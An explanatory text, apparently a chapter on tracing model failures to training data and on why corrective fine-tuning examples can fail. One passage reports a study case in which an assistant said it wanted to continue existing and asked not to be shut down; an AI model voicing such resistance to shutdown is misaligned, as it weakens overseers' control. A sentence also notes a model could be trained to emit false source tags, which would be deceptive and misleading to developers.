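Engineers who have located a fault inside the network can then ask which training examples caused it. More precisely, they ask how the wrong output would differ if a given example had been absent from the training data and nothing else had changed.

### Training again without the example

The direct way to find out whether a training example caused an output is to retrain the model without that example and compare the two outputs. Researchers judge faster methods against this leave-one-out retraining because it actually removes the example from training. But it takes one training run per example, so ranking the 55,000 images in a standard set of handwritten digits would take 55,000 runs. A large language model learns from billions of passages, and a company can rarely afford even one extra pretraining run to investigate a complaint.

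Two runs can also differ because of their random seeds alone, so one comparison can't separate the example's effect from chance. Suppose the loss on the correct answer varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, and leaving out the example changes it by 0.01 on average. A version of the earlier formula for comparing failure rates gives

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.1² / 0.01² ≈ 1,570

runs with the example, and as many without it.

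Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, found a related problem with ResNet-50 and the 1.2 million photographs of ImageNet. When they trained the finished network for two more passes through all the photographs, the loss on one test photograph fell by 0.679 and the loss on another rose by 0.066. Changes of this size can easily hide the effect of removing one photograph in 1.2 million, so they suggest measuring the effect of removing a group instead.

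Testing examples in groups also helps when they are redundant, as with the two outdated documents in the prompt. If the shop assistant's fine-tuning data included 300 old conversations that quoted 60 days for returns, removing any one of them would hardly change the answer, even if the 300 together caused the error.

Removing training examples one by one can't reveal every cause of a wrong output. If no example mentioned the 30-day limit, this test won't show that the limit was missing from the data. A habit that came from a reward signal, such as ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins, may not have started with any training document.

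### Deriving the influence function

*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted a statistical technique that estimates, without retraining, the effect of removing a training example. The technique uses calculus to find the effect of very slightly changing the example's weight in training, then extrapolates to removing it completely.

Let *L*(*z*, θ) be the loss on example *z* of a model with weights θ. Training on *n* examples finds the weights θ̂ that minimise the average loss. Now give one example *z* a small extra weight ε, so that training minimises

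average loss + ε *L*(*z*, θ).

At a minimum, every slope is zero. The average loss has zero slope at the old weights θ̂, but the new term adds a slope of ε∇*L*(*z*, θ̂), where ∇*L* is the gradient, the list of slopes for all the weights. The weights therefore have to move until the average loss has an equal and opposite slope. If they move by a small amount Δθ, the slope of the average loss changes by about **H**Δθ. Here **H** is the Hessian, a table that shows how much each slope changes as each weight moves. The new slopes add up to zero when

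**H**Δθ + ε∇*L*(*z*, θ̂) = 0, so that Δθ = −ε**H**⁻¹∇*L*(*z*, θ̂).

Each example counts for 1/*n* of the average, so removing it means setting ε to −1/*n*:

Δθ ≈ (1/*n*) **H**⁻¹∇*L*(*z*, θ̂).

To find the effect on a failing test case, multiply this movement by the slopes of the loss on that case:

change in test loss ≈ (1/*n*) ∇*L*(*z*_test, θ̂) · **H**⁻¹∇*L*(*z*, θ̂).

A positive result means that the model would do worse on the test case without the example, and a negative result means that it would do better.

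The Hessian accounts for how strongly the other examples hold the weights in place. Koh and Liang showed why this matters with a simple model that tells handwritten 1s from 7s. When they left **H** out of the formula, every training image of a 7 appeared to help the model recognise a test image of a 7. With **H** included, many of the 7s turned out to be harmful, because the model treated them as very different from the test image.

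### A model that predicts an average

The formula is easy to check on a model whose single weight θ is also its prediction. The training examples are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the loss on an example *x* is ½(θ − *x*)². Training sets θ to the mean of the examples, so the model predicts 4. Suppose the right answer is 2.

The slope of the loss on an example is θ − *x*, which for the 10 is 4 − 10 = −6. The slope rises by 1 whenever θ rises by 1, so **H** = 1. With four examples, the formula estimates that removing the 10 would move the prediction by

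(1/4) × 1 × (−6) = −1.5.

The mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2, so the true move is −2. The slope of the loss on the right answer is 4 − 2 = 2, so the formula predicts that the removal will change this loss by 2 × (−1.5) = −3. The loss actually falls by 2, from ½(4 − 2)² = 2 to 0. The table repeats the calculation for all four examples.

| Example removed | Estimated move | True move | Estimated change in loss | True change in loss |
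|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −1.5 | −2 | −3 | −2 |
| 3 | +0.25 | +0.33 | +0.5 | +0.72 |
| 2 | +0.5 | +0.67 | +1 | +1.56 |
| 1 | +0.75 | +1 | +1.5 | +2.5 |

The formula correctly identifies the 10 as the only harmful example and ranks the other three correctly, but it gets every size wrong. It underestimates how far the prediction moves because it divides by four examples when only three remain, an error that becomes negligible with a million examples. It also predicts that the loss will fall by 3, which is impossible because the loss starts at 2 and can't be negative. It overestimates the fall because it extends the slope at 4 in a straight line, while the true curve flattens as the prediction approaches 2.

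Koh and Liang compared the formula's estimates with the results of actual retraining on a one-layer model that classifies handwritten digits. They chose a digit that the model got wrong, then removed the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence one at a time, retraining the model without each. The estimated changes in loss closely matched the true ones.

### Deep networks

The derivation assumes that training has reached the lowest point of the loss and that there is only one such point. Neither assumption holds for a typical deep network. Many sets of weights fit the training data equally well, as in underspecified pipelines, so the weights can move in some directions without changing the average loss. The curvature in those directions is zero, so **H** has no inverse. Engineers also often stop training before the loss reaches its lowest point, to save money or avoid overfitting.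 *Steering by Influence* (2026) notes that the original formula is undefined for such networks.

The usual remedy is to replace **H** with a similar table that has no negative curvatures and add a small number λ, called damping, to the curvature in every direction. This makes the calculation possible but changes its result. In the example of the mean, a damping of 0.5 would raise the curvature from 1 to 1.5 and shrink the estimated move from −1.5 to −1.

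Basu and colleagues tested how well the estimates matched retraining in networks of different sizes. They used rank correlation, which is 1 if both methods put the examples in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. A tiny network that classified irises by their measurements reached 0.97 when trained with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and 0.51 without it. Widening a similar network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56.

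For the handwritten digit with the highest loss, the correlation was 0.87 in a network with 2,600 weights and 0.22 in ResNet-50. On ImageNet, it was below 0.15 for both photographs tested. Factors other than size also mattered, because VGG13, a fairly deep network, reached 0.63 on a set of small colour photographs. The correlation also varied with the failure being explained, ranging from 0.38 to 0.92 across test images in the network with 2,600 weights.

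These tests, like Koh and Liang's, mostly covered the training examples with the largest estimated influence. When Basu's team tried examples with middling scores, the match was much worse even in the small network, so a ranking deserves little trust below its top examples. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues still considered the reason for the fragility unclear in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023).

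### What the formula measures

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, argued that the estimates are accurate answers to a different question. They divided the mismatch with retraining into five parts:

- Retraining starts from random weights, whereas the formula describes a small change to the finished weights.
- Damping keeps the estimated weights close to the finished ones.
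- If the original training stopped early, training again without an example partly shows the effect of training for longer.
- The formula extends slopes in a straight line.
- Software can only approximate the multiplication by **H**⁻¹.

The straight-line approximation and the approximate multiplication cause errors in the calculation, but these contributed little to the mismatch. Most of it came from the starting point, the damping and the unfinished training, where the formula describes something different from what retraining does.

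Bae and colleagues introduced the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) to define what the formula does measure. They start with the trained network and raise the loss on one training example, while penalising changes in the network's weights and in its predictions on the training data. They then measure how the loss on the test case has changed. In effect, they make the network forget one example while changing as little else as possible.

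They removed randomly chosen examples from a digit dataset and correlated the formula's estimates with the changes that three procedures produced.

| Network | Retraining from the original random weights | Retraining from the finished weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-layer network | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
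| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The team removed only 20 examples per network, so each correlation with retraining is imprecise. But the correlations with the PBRF are far higher for every network. The two teams agree that influence functions are poor predictors of the result of retraining deep networks, but disagree about how much that matters.

Bae and colleagues point out that many uses don't need exact retraining, and they show that the PBRF can find mislabelled examples. Finding a root cause is harder, because an example may have mattered early in training by steering the network towards one of many equally good sets of weights. Making the finished network forget that example may then change very little. A high score is therefore a good reason to inspect an example, but an example with a low score may still have contributed to the failure.

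Bae's account is now the standard way to present the method. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for studying networks' internal computation, reports that the original form performs poorly in practice and then discusses the PBRF.

### Scaling to language models

For a model with 52 billion weights, the Hessian would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, too many to store. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, found a way to apply influence functions to models of this size. Until then, the largest network studied this way had 300 million weights.

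The EK-FAC approximation treats each layer separately and builds its curvature table from two much smaller ones, one for the activations entering the layer and one for the slopes at its output. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its full curvature table would have a trillion entries, but the two smaller tables have a million each. EK-FAC then corrects the curvature in each direction using measured values. It builds its tables once and reuses them for every failing output, whereas older methods repeat a slow calculation each time. This made EK-FAC orders of magnitude faster at similar accuracy.

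The method still needs a gradient for every training passage it considers. Grosse's team saved computation by comparing each gradient with dozens of outputs in a single pass through the data. They also tried computing gradients only for a shortlist of passages that shared words with the output, but such a shortlist omits passages related only in meaning. TRAK, another method from 2023, uses random projection to compress each gradient into a much shorter list of numbers, which also shrinks the curvature table.

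For each output they studied, Grosse and colleagues searched at least 10 million passages of 512 tokens, a fraction of the pretraining data. They defined a passage's influence as the estimated change in the logarithm of the output's probability if training had included one more copy of the passage. An influence of 1 would multiply the probability by about 2.7. Values above 0.1 were rare, and none of the eight outputs whose scores they plotted had a passage above 1. But in the model with 22 billion weights, the top 1% of passages accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the output. An engineer tracing a typical wrong answer will probably find many documents with small effects rather than one bad document.

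For larger models, the most influential training passages were less similar in wording to the answer. In one test, an assistant replied that it would like to continue existing and asked not to be shut down. For a model with 810 million weights, the top passages merely shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the answer. For the model with 52 billion weights, they included a scene in which a spaceship's computer talks with its crew before a parting, and another about a man near death in a desert.

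The scores were also surprisingly sensitive to word order. A passage had significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. For the shop assistant, a document that mentioned free returns and then 60 days could score highly, while one that mentioned them in reverse order would score close to zero.

Grosse and colleagues checked EK-FAC against the PBRF, but they acknowledge that they didn't test how well the PBRF captures what happens in training. They also studied only pretraining, so their results can help explain why a model was able to produce a response, but not why an assistant produced that response rather than another after fine-tuning.

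### A test with invented facts

To check whether such methods pick the right documents, researchers need to know which documents taught the model a fact. They can't be sure with ordinary facts, which may appear in many training documents. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, avoided this problem by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-4B, an open model, on invented facts. Their benchmark, CATT, has two tasks. In one, the model learns that a made-up function always returns the same made-up value. In the other, it learns to send objects to different queues according to a single attribute, such as whether a vehicle has stalled.

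Each fact appears in *N* differently worded documents. The researchers ask the model about the fact in a form it hasn't seen, and the attribution method ranks all the training documents. The method's score is the share of the *N* correct documents that it ranks in the top *N*. The researchers can then change one property of the data at a time.

Redundancy made the methods much worse. On the function task, raising *N* from 1 to 50 lowered TRAK's score from about 0.9 to below 0.1, and EK-FAC's from 0.70 to 0.45. Adding distractors, documents worded like the question but about an irrelevant function, reduced TRAK's score to nearly zero for every *N* and also lowered EK-FAC's. On the queue task, no gradient-based method scored above 0.32.

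Yu and colleagues traced much of the problem to averaging. A document's score is the average of its tokens' scores, but usually only a few tokens contain the evidence. Suppose one token in a relevant 200-token document scores 10 and the others score 0. The document's average is 0.05, so an irrelevant document whose tokens all score 0.1 would rank higher. If the method averages only the ten highest token scores, the relevant document gets 1 and the irrelevant one still gets 0.1.

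The usual loss makes this worse. If the model gives a token the probability *p*, the loss on that token is −ln *p*. An alternative called the negative log-odds, −ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)], compares the token's probability with that of all other tokens together. The gradients of the two losses point in the same direction, but their sizes differ:

gradient of −ln *p* = (1 − *p*) × gradient of −ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)].

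By the end of training, the model may assign a probability *p* of 0.99 to the token that states the fact. The usual loss scales each token's contribution by 1 − *p*, so this token keeps only 1% of its contribution. An irrelevant word that is hard to predict, with a probability of 0.2, keeps 80%.

The researchers tried both changes on a simple method that multiplies gradients without a Hessian, using the function task with 50 documents per fact and distractors. The method first scored 0.01. Keeping only the top ten tokens raised the score to 0.30, and changing the loss raised it to 0.35. Together, the changes gave a perfect score of 1.00. On average across the benchmark, they improved six methods by 35 to 72 percentage points.

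CATT measures whether a method finds the documents that state a fact. To test whether the chosen documents also affect the model's answers, the team used an older set of factual questions, removed the highest-ranked documents, and retrained the model with eight random seeds. When they removed the largest number of documents, accuracy dropped by 8% with the original version of TRAK and by 40% with the new loss. For EK-FAC, using the new loss and keeping only the top tokens increased the drop from 30% to 46%. Keeping only the top tokens made little difference in this test, so most of the benefit came from the new loss.

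This is the strongest evidence for the improved methods, because the researchers tested them by retraining without the suspected group. The evidence is still limited, because CATT's answers are one token long and each model learned only one kind of task. The best number of tokens to keep also varies by task, and an engineer investigating a real failure has no list of correct documents to help choose that number.

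### Training on the wrong output

The influence formula gives the same result if the training example and the test case swap places. This suggests a cheaper experiment: train the finished model briefly on the wrong output, and see which training examples it now handles differently. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, developed this idea into a method called DABGO. It works as follows:

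1. Copy the model twice. Train one copy for ten steps to make the output more likely, and the other for ten steps to make it less likely. Smaller steps for weights that matter most to the training data keep the copies from losing much of what they had learned.
2. Calculate the loss of both copies on every training passage.
3. Rank the passages by the size of the difference between the two losses.

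DABGO needs no gradients for individual training passages, which saves a great deal of computation, but both copies have to process the whole training set for each output. It ranks passages by the size of the difference, regardless of its direction, so the ranking doesn't distinguish passages that promoted the output from those that opposed it.

Berdoz and colleagues tested DABGO on two small language models similar to GPT-2, one trained on Wikipedia abstracts and the other on literary texts. They measured success by training the original model for one step on the top-ranked passages and recording how much the output's probability changed. They compared DABGO with several other methods, including BM25, a search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight.

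On Wikipedia, BM25's top-ranked passage changed the probability by 159% on average, compared with 134% for DABGO's and 1.6% for a random passage. DABGO did better than BM25 with three or more passages. On the literary texts, DABGO's top 20 passages changed the probability by 471% and BM25's by 104%. Random passages changed it by 43%, so good attribution had little to do with much of the effect on this small model.

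The measure also favours DABGO, because both involve taking training steps on one text and looking at the effect on another. The researchers therefore ran an independent check. For four sentences from the literary model, they removed the 20, 50 or 100 top-ranked passages and trained a new model from scratch each time. Removing DABGO's choices raised the loss on the sentences more than removing any other method's choices. This supports the method, but four sentences are very few, and nobody can repeat the check on a large commercial model.

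### Searching for matching text

An engineer with access to the training data can also search it for passages that contain the same wording as the wrong answer. OLMoTrace, a tool that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, does this for the institute's open OLMo models.

Search is fast and often works surprisingly well. In Yu and colleagues' benchmark, BM25, which ranks documents by the words they share with a query, performed strongly throughout, while most gradient-based methods failed. But the benchmark used invented functions whose names appeared only in documents about them, which made matching by shared words unusually easy.

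Shared wording doesn't show that a passage caused the output. Thousands of documents may contain the same common phrase, and the model might have produced it without any particular one of them. The passages that did influence the output may also use different words, as in the example of the man in the desert. When Berdoz and colleagues retrained their literary model without the passages BM25 had selected for shared words, the loss rose less than when they removed the passages DABGO had selected.

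A search can still find examples to test properly. Suppose a search of the shop assistant's fine-tuning data for "60 days" turns up the 300 old conversations. Fine-tuning takes much less computation than pretraining, so engineers may be able to repeat it several times without those conversations, using different random seeds. They should also repeat it several times without 300 unrelated conversations, to check that the effect doesn't come from having less data. If the error disappears only when the old conversations are missing, they caused it. If it persists without them, the model may have picked up the figure in pretraining, since many shops do offer 60 days.

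### Training a model to name its sources

All these methods try to reconstruct information that training didn't record. Mo and colleagues propose DebugLM, which records it during training. They give each dataset a tag, a special token that stands for its name. The model trains on two versions of every example. One is an ordinary request and response. The other adds a debugging token before the request and the dataset's tag after the response. Training minimizes the sum of the two losses, so the model learns to answer normally in daily use and to add a tag when a developer includes the debugging token.

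The researchers trained two models with 8 billion weights each on five datasets, using four for supervised fine-tuning and the fifth for reinforcement learning. They then asked the models questions that weren't in the training data and checked whether the tag matched the dataset each question came from. For comparison, they also tried to identify the dataset with two kinds of text matching and with a separate classifier, a model with 1 billion weights trained only for this task.

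| Method | Accuracy with Llama-3-8B | Accuracy with Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| DebugLM | 95.9% | 95.7% |
| Separate classifier | 98.0% | 98.6% |
| Longest shared word sequence | 94.4% | 94.2% |
| BM25 | 58.0% | 57.2% |

DebugLM was accurate, but a much smaller model without access to the larger model's weights did slightly better. The datasets covered subjects as different as medical advice and the lives of fictional authors, so a question's topic often revealed its source. A model could score just as well by learning to recognise topics, so the test can't show that the tag reflects how the model arrived at its answer.

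In harder tests, Mo and colleagues turned some questions into multiple choice, so that the answer was a single letter. Text matching then failed, sometimes almost completely, because a letter gave it nothing to match. DebugLM, which could still use the question, remained accurate. It also did better than the text-matching methods when the researchers used much finer tags, one for each of 199 fictional authors.

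Some questions required information from two sources. DebugLM named both in more than 99% of cases, compared with about 95% for the classifier. But the researchers sampled ten answers to each question and counted the question as correct if both tags appeared anywhere among them, even alongside wrong tags. An engineer who saw several different tags across ten answers would still have to work out which were correct.

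The method works only if developers tag the data before training, so it can't help with a model already in use. Mo and colleagues also don't know whether it would work with millions of overlapping sources, and they warn that someone could deliberately train a model to produce false tags. Even a correct tag narrows the search only to a dataset or one of its labelled parts, which may contain thousands of harmless examples. In their main experiments, they didn't retrain a model without the dataset its tag identified, so we don't know how often removing that dataset would have changed the answer.

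## Why adding examples of a failure can fail to teach the rule

Engineers usually repair a group of failures by writing correct answers for some of them and fine-tuning the model on those answers. They want the model to learn the rule behind the answers, but many different rules would produce the same answers.

Suppose the shop assistant still tells customers that returns are free for 60 days. Engineers add ten conversations in which a customer asks how long they have to return a pair of shoes, and the assistant answers "30 days". Fine-tuning would lower the loss on all ten if the model learned any of these rules:

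- Returns are free for 30 days.
- Returns of shoes are free for 30 days.
- The answer to any question about a time limit is 30 days.
- These ten questions, word for word, have the answer "30 days".

Only the first rule is right. With the shoe rule, the assistant still gets coats wrong. With the time-limit rule, it also starts to get the two-year warranty wrong. Memorising the ten questions doesn't help when a user words the question differently. All four rules fit the examples, so which one the assistant learns depends on how training moves the weights. Training tends to reach a rule that requires only a small change to the existing weights.

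### A correct example that makes a model worse

Another model that adds up three weighted measurements shows how this happens. The right answer is always the first measurement plus the third, so the true weights are (1, 0, 1). The only training example is the input (0, 0, 1) with the correct label 1.

Training starts with all weights at zero. The first two measurements in the example are zero, so their weights have no effect on the loss and stay at zero. The model learns (0, 0, 1), the smallest weights that fit its data. In use, the three measurements vary independently around zero, with variances of 1, 9 and 1. The mean squared error is then the sum of each weight's squared error times the variance of its measurement. Only the first weight is wrong, so the total is (0 − 1)² × 1 = 1.

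The engineers now find a failure. For the input (1, 1, 0) the model predicts 0, and the right answer is 1. They add this case with its correct label and continue training. The first two measurements are equal here, so their weights have the same slope, and every step raises both by the same amount. Training ends at (0.5, 0.5, 1). The squared error on the corrective example has fallen from 1 to 0, but the mean squared error is now

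(0.5 − 1)² × 1 + (0.5 − 0)² × 9 = 0.25 + 2.25 = 2.5.

The label was correct, and the model could have represented the true rule exactly. But the example didn't show which measurement mattered, so training split the credit equally between the relevant measurement and an irrelevant one that varies widely in use.

Repeating the example makes this worse. With a step size of 0.1, the errors change as follows:

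| Steps on the corrective example | First and second weights | Squared error on the example | Mean squared error in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 1.11 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.01 | 2.10 |
| No further change | 0.50 | 0.00 | 2.50 |

One step helps, but after three the model is worse than before the repair. Giving the example five times the weight produces the result in the last row after a single step. An engineer who watches only the corrective example sees steady progress throughout. A large network can also memorise the example's exact wording, and repetition makes that more likely.

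### When a correct example does harm

The three-weight case follows one in Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, who work out exactly when the harm occurs. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the true values of the first two weights, and λ₁ and λ₂ the variances of their measurements. Adding the input (1, 1, 0) with its correct label raises the mean squared error if and only if

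λ₂(θ₁ − 3θ₂) > λ₁(3θ₁ − θ₂).

Here the left side is 9 and the right side is 3. If the second measurement had a variance below 3, the same example would have improved the model.

They also prove a general version for linear models that fit their training data exactly with the smallest possible weights. An added example always corrects the model in one direction but can introduce errors in others, so the net effect on error depends on how much each direction matters in use. They list three conditions, any one of which ensures that a correctly labelled addition can't raise the average error. In the three-weight model, the conditions are that all the measurements vary equally, that the examples together determine every weight, or that the single added example involves only one measurement.

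The second condition suggests a repair that needs only one more example. If the engineers also add the input (1, −1, 0) with its correct label 1, the first two weights must add up to 1, and the first minus the second must also equal 1, so they must be 1 and 0. The new example reverses the sign of the irrelevant measurement while the answer stays the same.

Engineers often don't know which feature is irrelevant. Raghunathan and colleagues therefore study robust self-training, which uses the old model to label many ordinary inputs and trains the new model on those as well as on the added examples. This keeps the new model's predictions close to the old ones on ordinary inputs. In the three-weight model, the best way to fit the corrective example while changing ordinary predictions as little as possible is to set the weights to (0.9, 0.1, 1). Raising the second weight would change many ordinary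 predictions, so most of the adjustment goes to the first. The mean squared error falls to 0.1, and engineers don't have to specify which feature matters.

Robust self-training has been proved never to raise the average error of linear models when the labels contain no errors. For neural networks, the evidence comes from experiments on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The networks were trained on altered photographs chosen because the current network misclassified them, with the correct labels kept. Robust self-training also used 500,000 unlabelled photographs.

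| Alteration | Training | Accuracy on ordinary photographs | Accuracy on altered photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny pixel changes | Standard | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| | With altered photographs | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| | With robust self-training as well | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| Rotations and shifts | Standard | 94.6% | 0.2% |
| | With altered photographs | 95.0% | 73.9% |
| | With robust self-training as well | 95.8% | 75.1% |

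Adding examples with pixel changes lowered ordinary accuracy by 7.9 percentage points, and robust self-training recovered 4.5 of those points. Adding rotated examples did not lower ordinary accuracy. The drop in accuracy from pixel changes also shrank as the number of labelled training photographs grew, which supports the explanation that the data had been consistent with too many rules.

### One cue replaces another

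Networks often rely on shortcuts, cues that predict the answer in the training data but not reliably in use. When there are several, training that discourages reliance on one can increase reliance on another. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) tested this in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* with UrbanCars, a set of composite images that each show a car against a background with another object beside it. The network has to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks.

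In training, the background matched the car 95% of the time, and so did the object beside it. A city car usually stood in an alley next to something like a fire hydrant, and a country car on a forest road next to something like a cow. Both cues were misleading in only 0.25% of the training images. The test images had no such pattern.

One common remedy is to discard images until usual and unusual cases are equally frequent, which gives the earlier failures much more influence. The table shows its effect on ResNet-50, the image classifier from the earlier experiments.

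| Training | Average, weighted as in training | Unusual background | Unusual object | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.6% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| Backgrounds balanced | 92.6% | 93.9% | 56.2% | 56.8% |
| Objects balanced | 93.1% | 32.9% | 95.6% | 30.7% |
| Both balanced | 71.1% | 66.4% | 70.8% | 64.8% |

Balancing the backgrounds corrected most of the background errors that engineers would have noticed, but accuracy on cars with an unusual object fell by 30 points. Balancing the objects reduced accuracy even more on cars with an unusual background. Balancing both closed most of the accuracy gaps, but it left only about 1% of the images to train on, and accuracy fell for the usual cases.

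Another method, Just Train Twice, is close to what engineers do when they add their model's failures to the training data. It trains a model briefly, collects the training examples that the model gets wrong, and trains again with more weight on them. When the first model had seen the data once, the accuracy lost on unusual backgrounds fell from 15.3 to 8.1 points, but the accuracy lost on unusual objects rose from 11.2 to 13.3. When the first model had seen the data twice, the final model lost 5.3 points on unusual objects and 23.3 on unusual backgrounds. The network learns to use the background before it learns to use the object, so the mistakes collected depend on how long the first model trains.

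Li and colleagues also tested photographs from ImageNet, where the side effects were much smaller. ResNet-50 had learned to associate a watermark with cardboard cartons, because many training photographs of cartons carried one. Adding a watermark to every test photograph lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points. Training on photographs with random watermarks reduced the drop to 5.8 points, while a measure of reliance on the background rose only from 5.19 to 5.34. In some other cases, recognition of watermarked cartons shifted by six points, but that is only three of the class's 50 test photographs. The UrbanCars result shows only that the harm can be large when two cues are strong.

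### Why the other cue takes over

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) explains the effect with a linear model. Each cue adds to the right answer's score when it agrees with that answer and subtracts when it disagrees, and the model is right when the total is above zero. Suppose the car itself contributes 1, the background 2 and the object 1.5.

| Image | All cues in use | Background removed | Both removed |
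|---|---|---|---|
| Both cues usual | 4.5, right | 2.5, right | 1, right |
| Unusual background | 0.5, right | 2.5, right | 1, right |
| Unusual object | 1.5, right | −0.5, **wrong** | 1, right |
| Both unusual | −2.5, wrong | −0.5, wrong | 1, right |

The background cue had been compensating for the misleading object, so removing that cue exposes an error already latent in the model. The worst group still improves, from −2.5 to −0.5. Alavi proves that in this model the worst group's accuracy never falls as training removes more cues, even though particular groups can get worse. Engineers who track only the worst group, or only the group they set out to repair, would therefore miss the new errors.

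Once the background no longer matters, an image with an unusual object gets the same score whether its background is usual or not. Li's results closely fit this. Before the backgrounds were balanced, accuracy for cars where only the object was unusual differed by 58 points from accuracy for cars where both cues were unusual. Afterward, the two accuracies were 56.2% and 56.8%.

In Alavi's simulations, the theory predicted the direction of 99.4% of the changes in group accuracy. But when the cue was randomised in only half of the training inputs, just 35% of the predicted declines occurred, because the model still partly used the cue. It is less clear how cues interact in larger models. *MiMu* (2025) presents a method for reducing reliance on several shortcuts in transformers, the type of network behind most language models, but says that how the shortcuts interact is unknown. *Navigating Shortcuts,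 Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, says it is still unclear how best to remove shortcuts when fine-tuning a pretrained model.

Alavi also shows how much damage one wrong label can do. Suppose software creates corrective examples by replacing the backgrounds of photographs, and in one of them it accidentally turns the truck into a sedan but keeps the label "country car". Let *u* be the car's contribution to the score and *v* the contribution of the object beside it, which still matches the label. To fit this example, the model needs *v* − *u* > 0, so the object has to outweigh the car. The model then misclassifies any correctly labelled car with a misleading object, because its score, *u* − *v*, is below zero.

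In a simulation with 1,000 examples, one such error reduced the worst group's accuracy to zero after 873 training steps, when the model fitted the error. Accuracy falls this far only if the remaining cue matches the label in every other training example. A single genuine counterexample restores some weight on the car, and a penalty on large weights makes the model less sensitive to wrong labels. Still, the result is a good reason to check a sample of automatically generated corrections by hand.

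### Questions chosen because they are hard

Corrective examples are an unusual sample because someone selected them for defeating a particular model. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) tested whether such a sample makes good training data. They randomly assigned workers to two groups. One group wrote questions while interacting with a model and tried to make it answer wrongly, while the other wrote questions without a model. Random assignment matters because people who choose to write trick questions may differ from those who don't.

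Models trained on questions written to make a model fail usually did better on other questions of that kind, but worse on varied question sets from other sources. A team that tests its repair only on more failures collected in the same way could therefore see an improvement while ordinary users see a decline. The experiment used models from before 2021 and only one task, answering questions about a passage, so it is weak evidence about the size of the effect today.

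Examples can also be hard to learn because the model lacks the facts it needs. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to answer factual questions from memory and varied the share of training examples whose answers the model didn't already know. The model learned unfamiliar facts much more slowly than familiar ones. As it learned the unfamiliar facts, it became more likely to give wrong answers about facts it had known before.

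One explanation is that training on an unfamiliar fact teaches the model the fact but also gives it practice in stating things it has no basis for. A correct list of Karpathy's papers, for example, could make the model more willing to invent papers for other researchers. Since the model learns unfamiliar examples slowly, one precaution is to stop training before it has fitted them all. In the three-weight model, similarly, the first step helped and later ones did harm.

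### When added examples do generalise

Corrective examples can still work well, as they did in the experiment with rotated photographs, where they didn't reduce accuracy on ordinary ones. Rotation is a favourable case because software can produce any number of examples in which the angle varies but the label stays the same. A network can't fit such data by memorising one angle. In the lightning rod experiment, examples that confirmed true claims also helped correct a rule that the original examples had made too broad.

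Alavi's paper also describes a procedure that starts from an image classifier's mistakes but doesn't train on them directly. Software compares misclassified photographs with ones the classifier got right confidently, and a language model suggests what differs, such as a background of water instead of land. The software then edits that feature in other photographs and compares the change in the classifier's score with the change caused by an equally large edit that shouldn't matter, such as swapping one water background for another. Only features that pass this test lead to new training examples.

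When the procedure could choose from the exact edits used to build the test sets, it did better than methods that use labelled groups on two benchmarks, including UrbanCars. When it had to generate the edits itself, it improved on ordinary training in five of six benchmarks but did worse than with the exact edits. So failures can be a good source of training data if someone first identifies the feature they share and then varies it.

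For the shop assistant, the engineers' examples would have to meet several conditions:

- Everything that shouldn't affect the answer varies, including the product, the wording and the language.
- Some examples resemble the failures but need a different answer, such as questions about the warranty.
- The right answer follows from something the model knows or has in its prompt. If the return limit changes every season, it belongs in the prompt.
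- The labels are correct, including those that software produced.
- There are enough examples to settle the rule, or the training method keeps the model close to its old behaviour elsewhere.

In Alavi's model, training on the added examples can correct the output without removing every misleading cue, as long as the relevant evidence outweighs the remaining cues combined. In the car example, the car contributes 1, so the network could keep using the misleading object and still give the right output if the object's contribution fell from 1.5 to below 1.

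### Assigning a cause before training

Corrective examples do nothing useful if the model wasn't at fault. Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, describe a customer-service system that checks this before any failure reaches training. It handles complaints about food deliveries in seven regions for Keeta, a service of the Chinese company Meituan. The company wanted to replace GPT-5.4 with its own model, a fine-tuned version of Gemma-4-31B, an open model with 31 billion weights. Failures go through the following steps:

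1. A separate, more capable model inspects conversations for errors, and an independent reviewer has to confirm each one.
2. The system looks for the cause. Where feasible, it replays the conversation and changes the model, the instructions and the tools separately. Faulty instructions and tools go to the people who maintain them, and the system discards a failure if the inspector was wrong.
3. If the model was at fault, the system finds its first wrong decision and removes everything after it.
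4. Another model writes the smallest correction that would put that decision right, and a verifier checks it.
5. The system limits near-identical corrections. It typically keeps at most two for a repeated type of request for a human agent, and at most five for formulaic expressions of sympathy.

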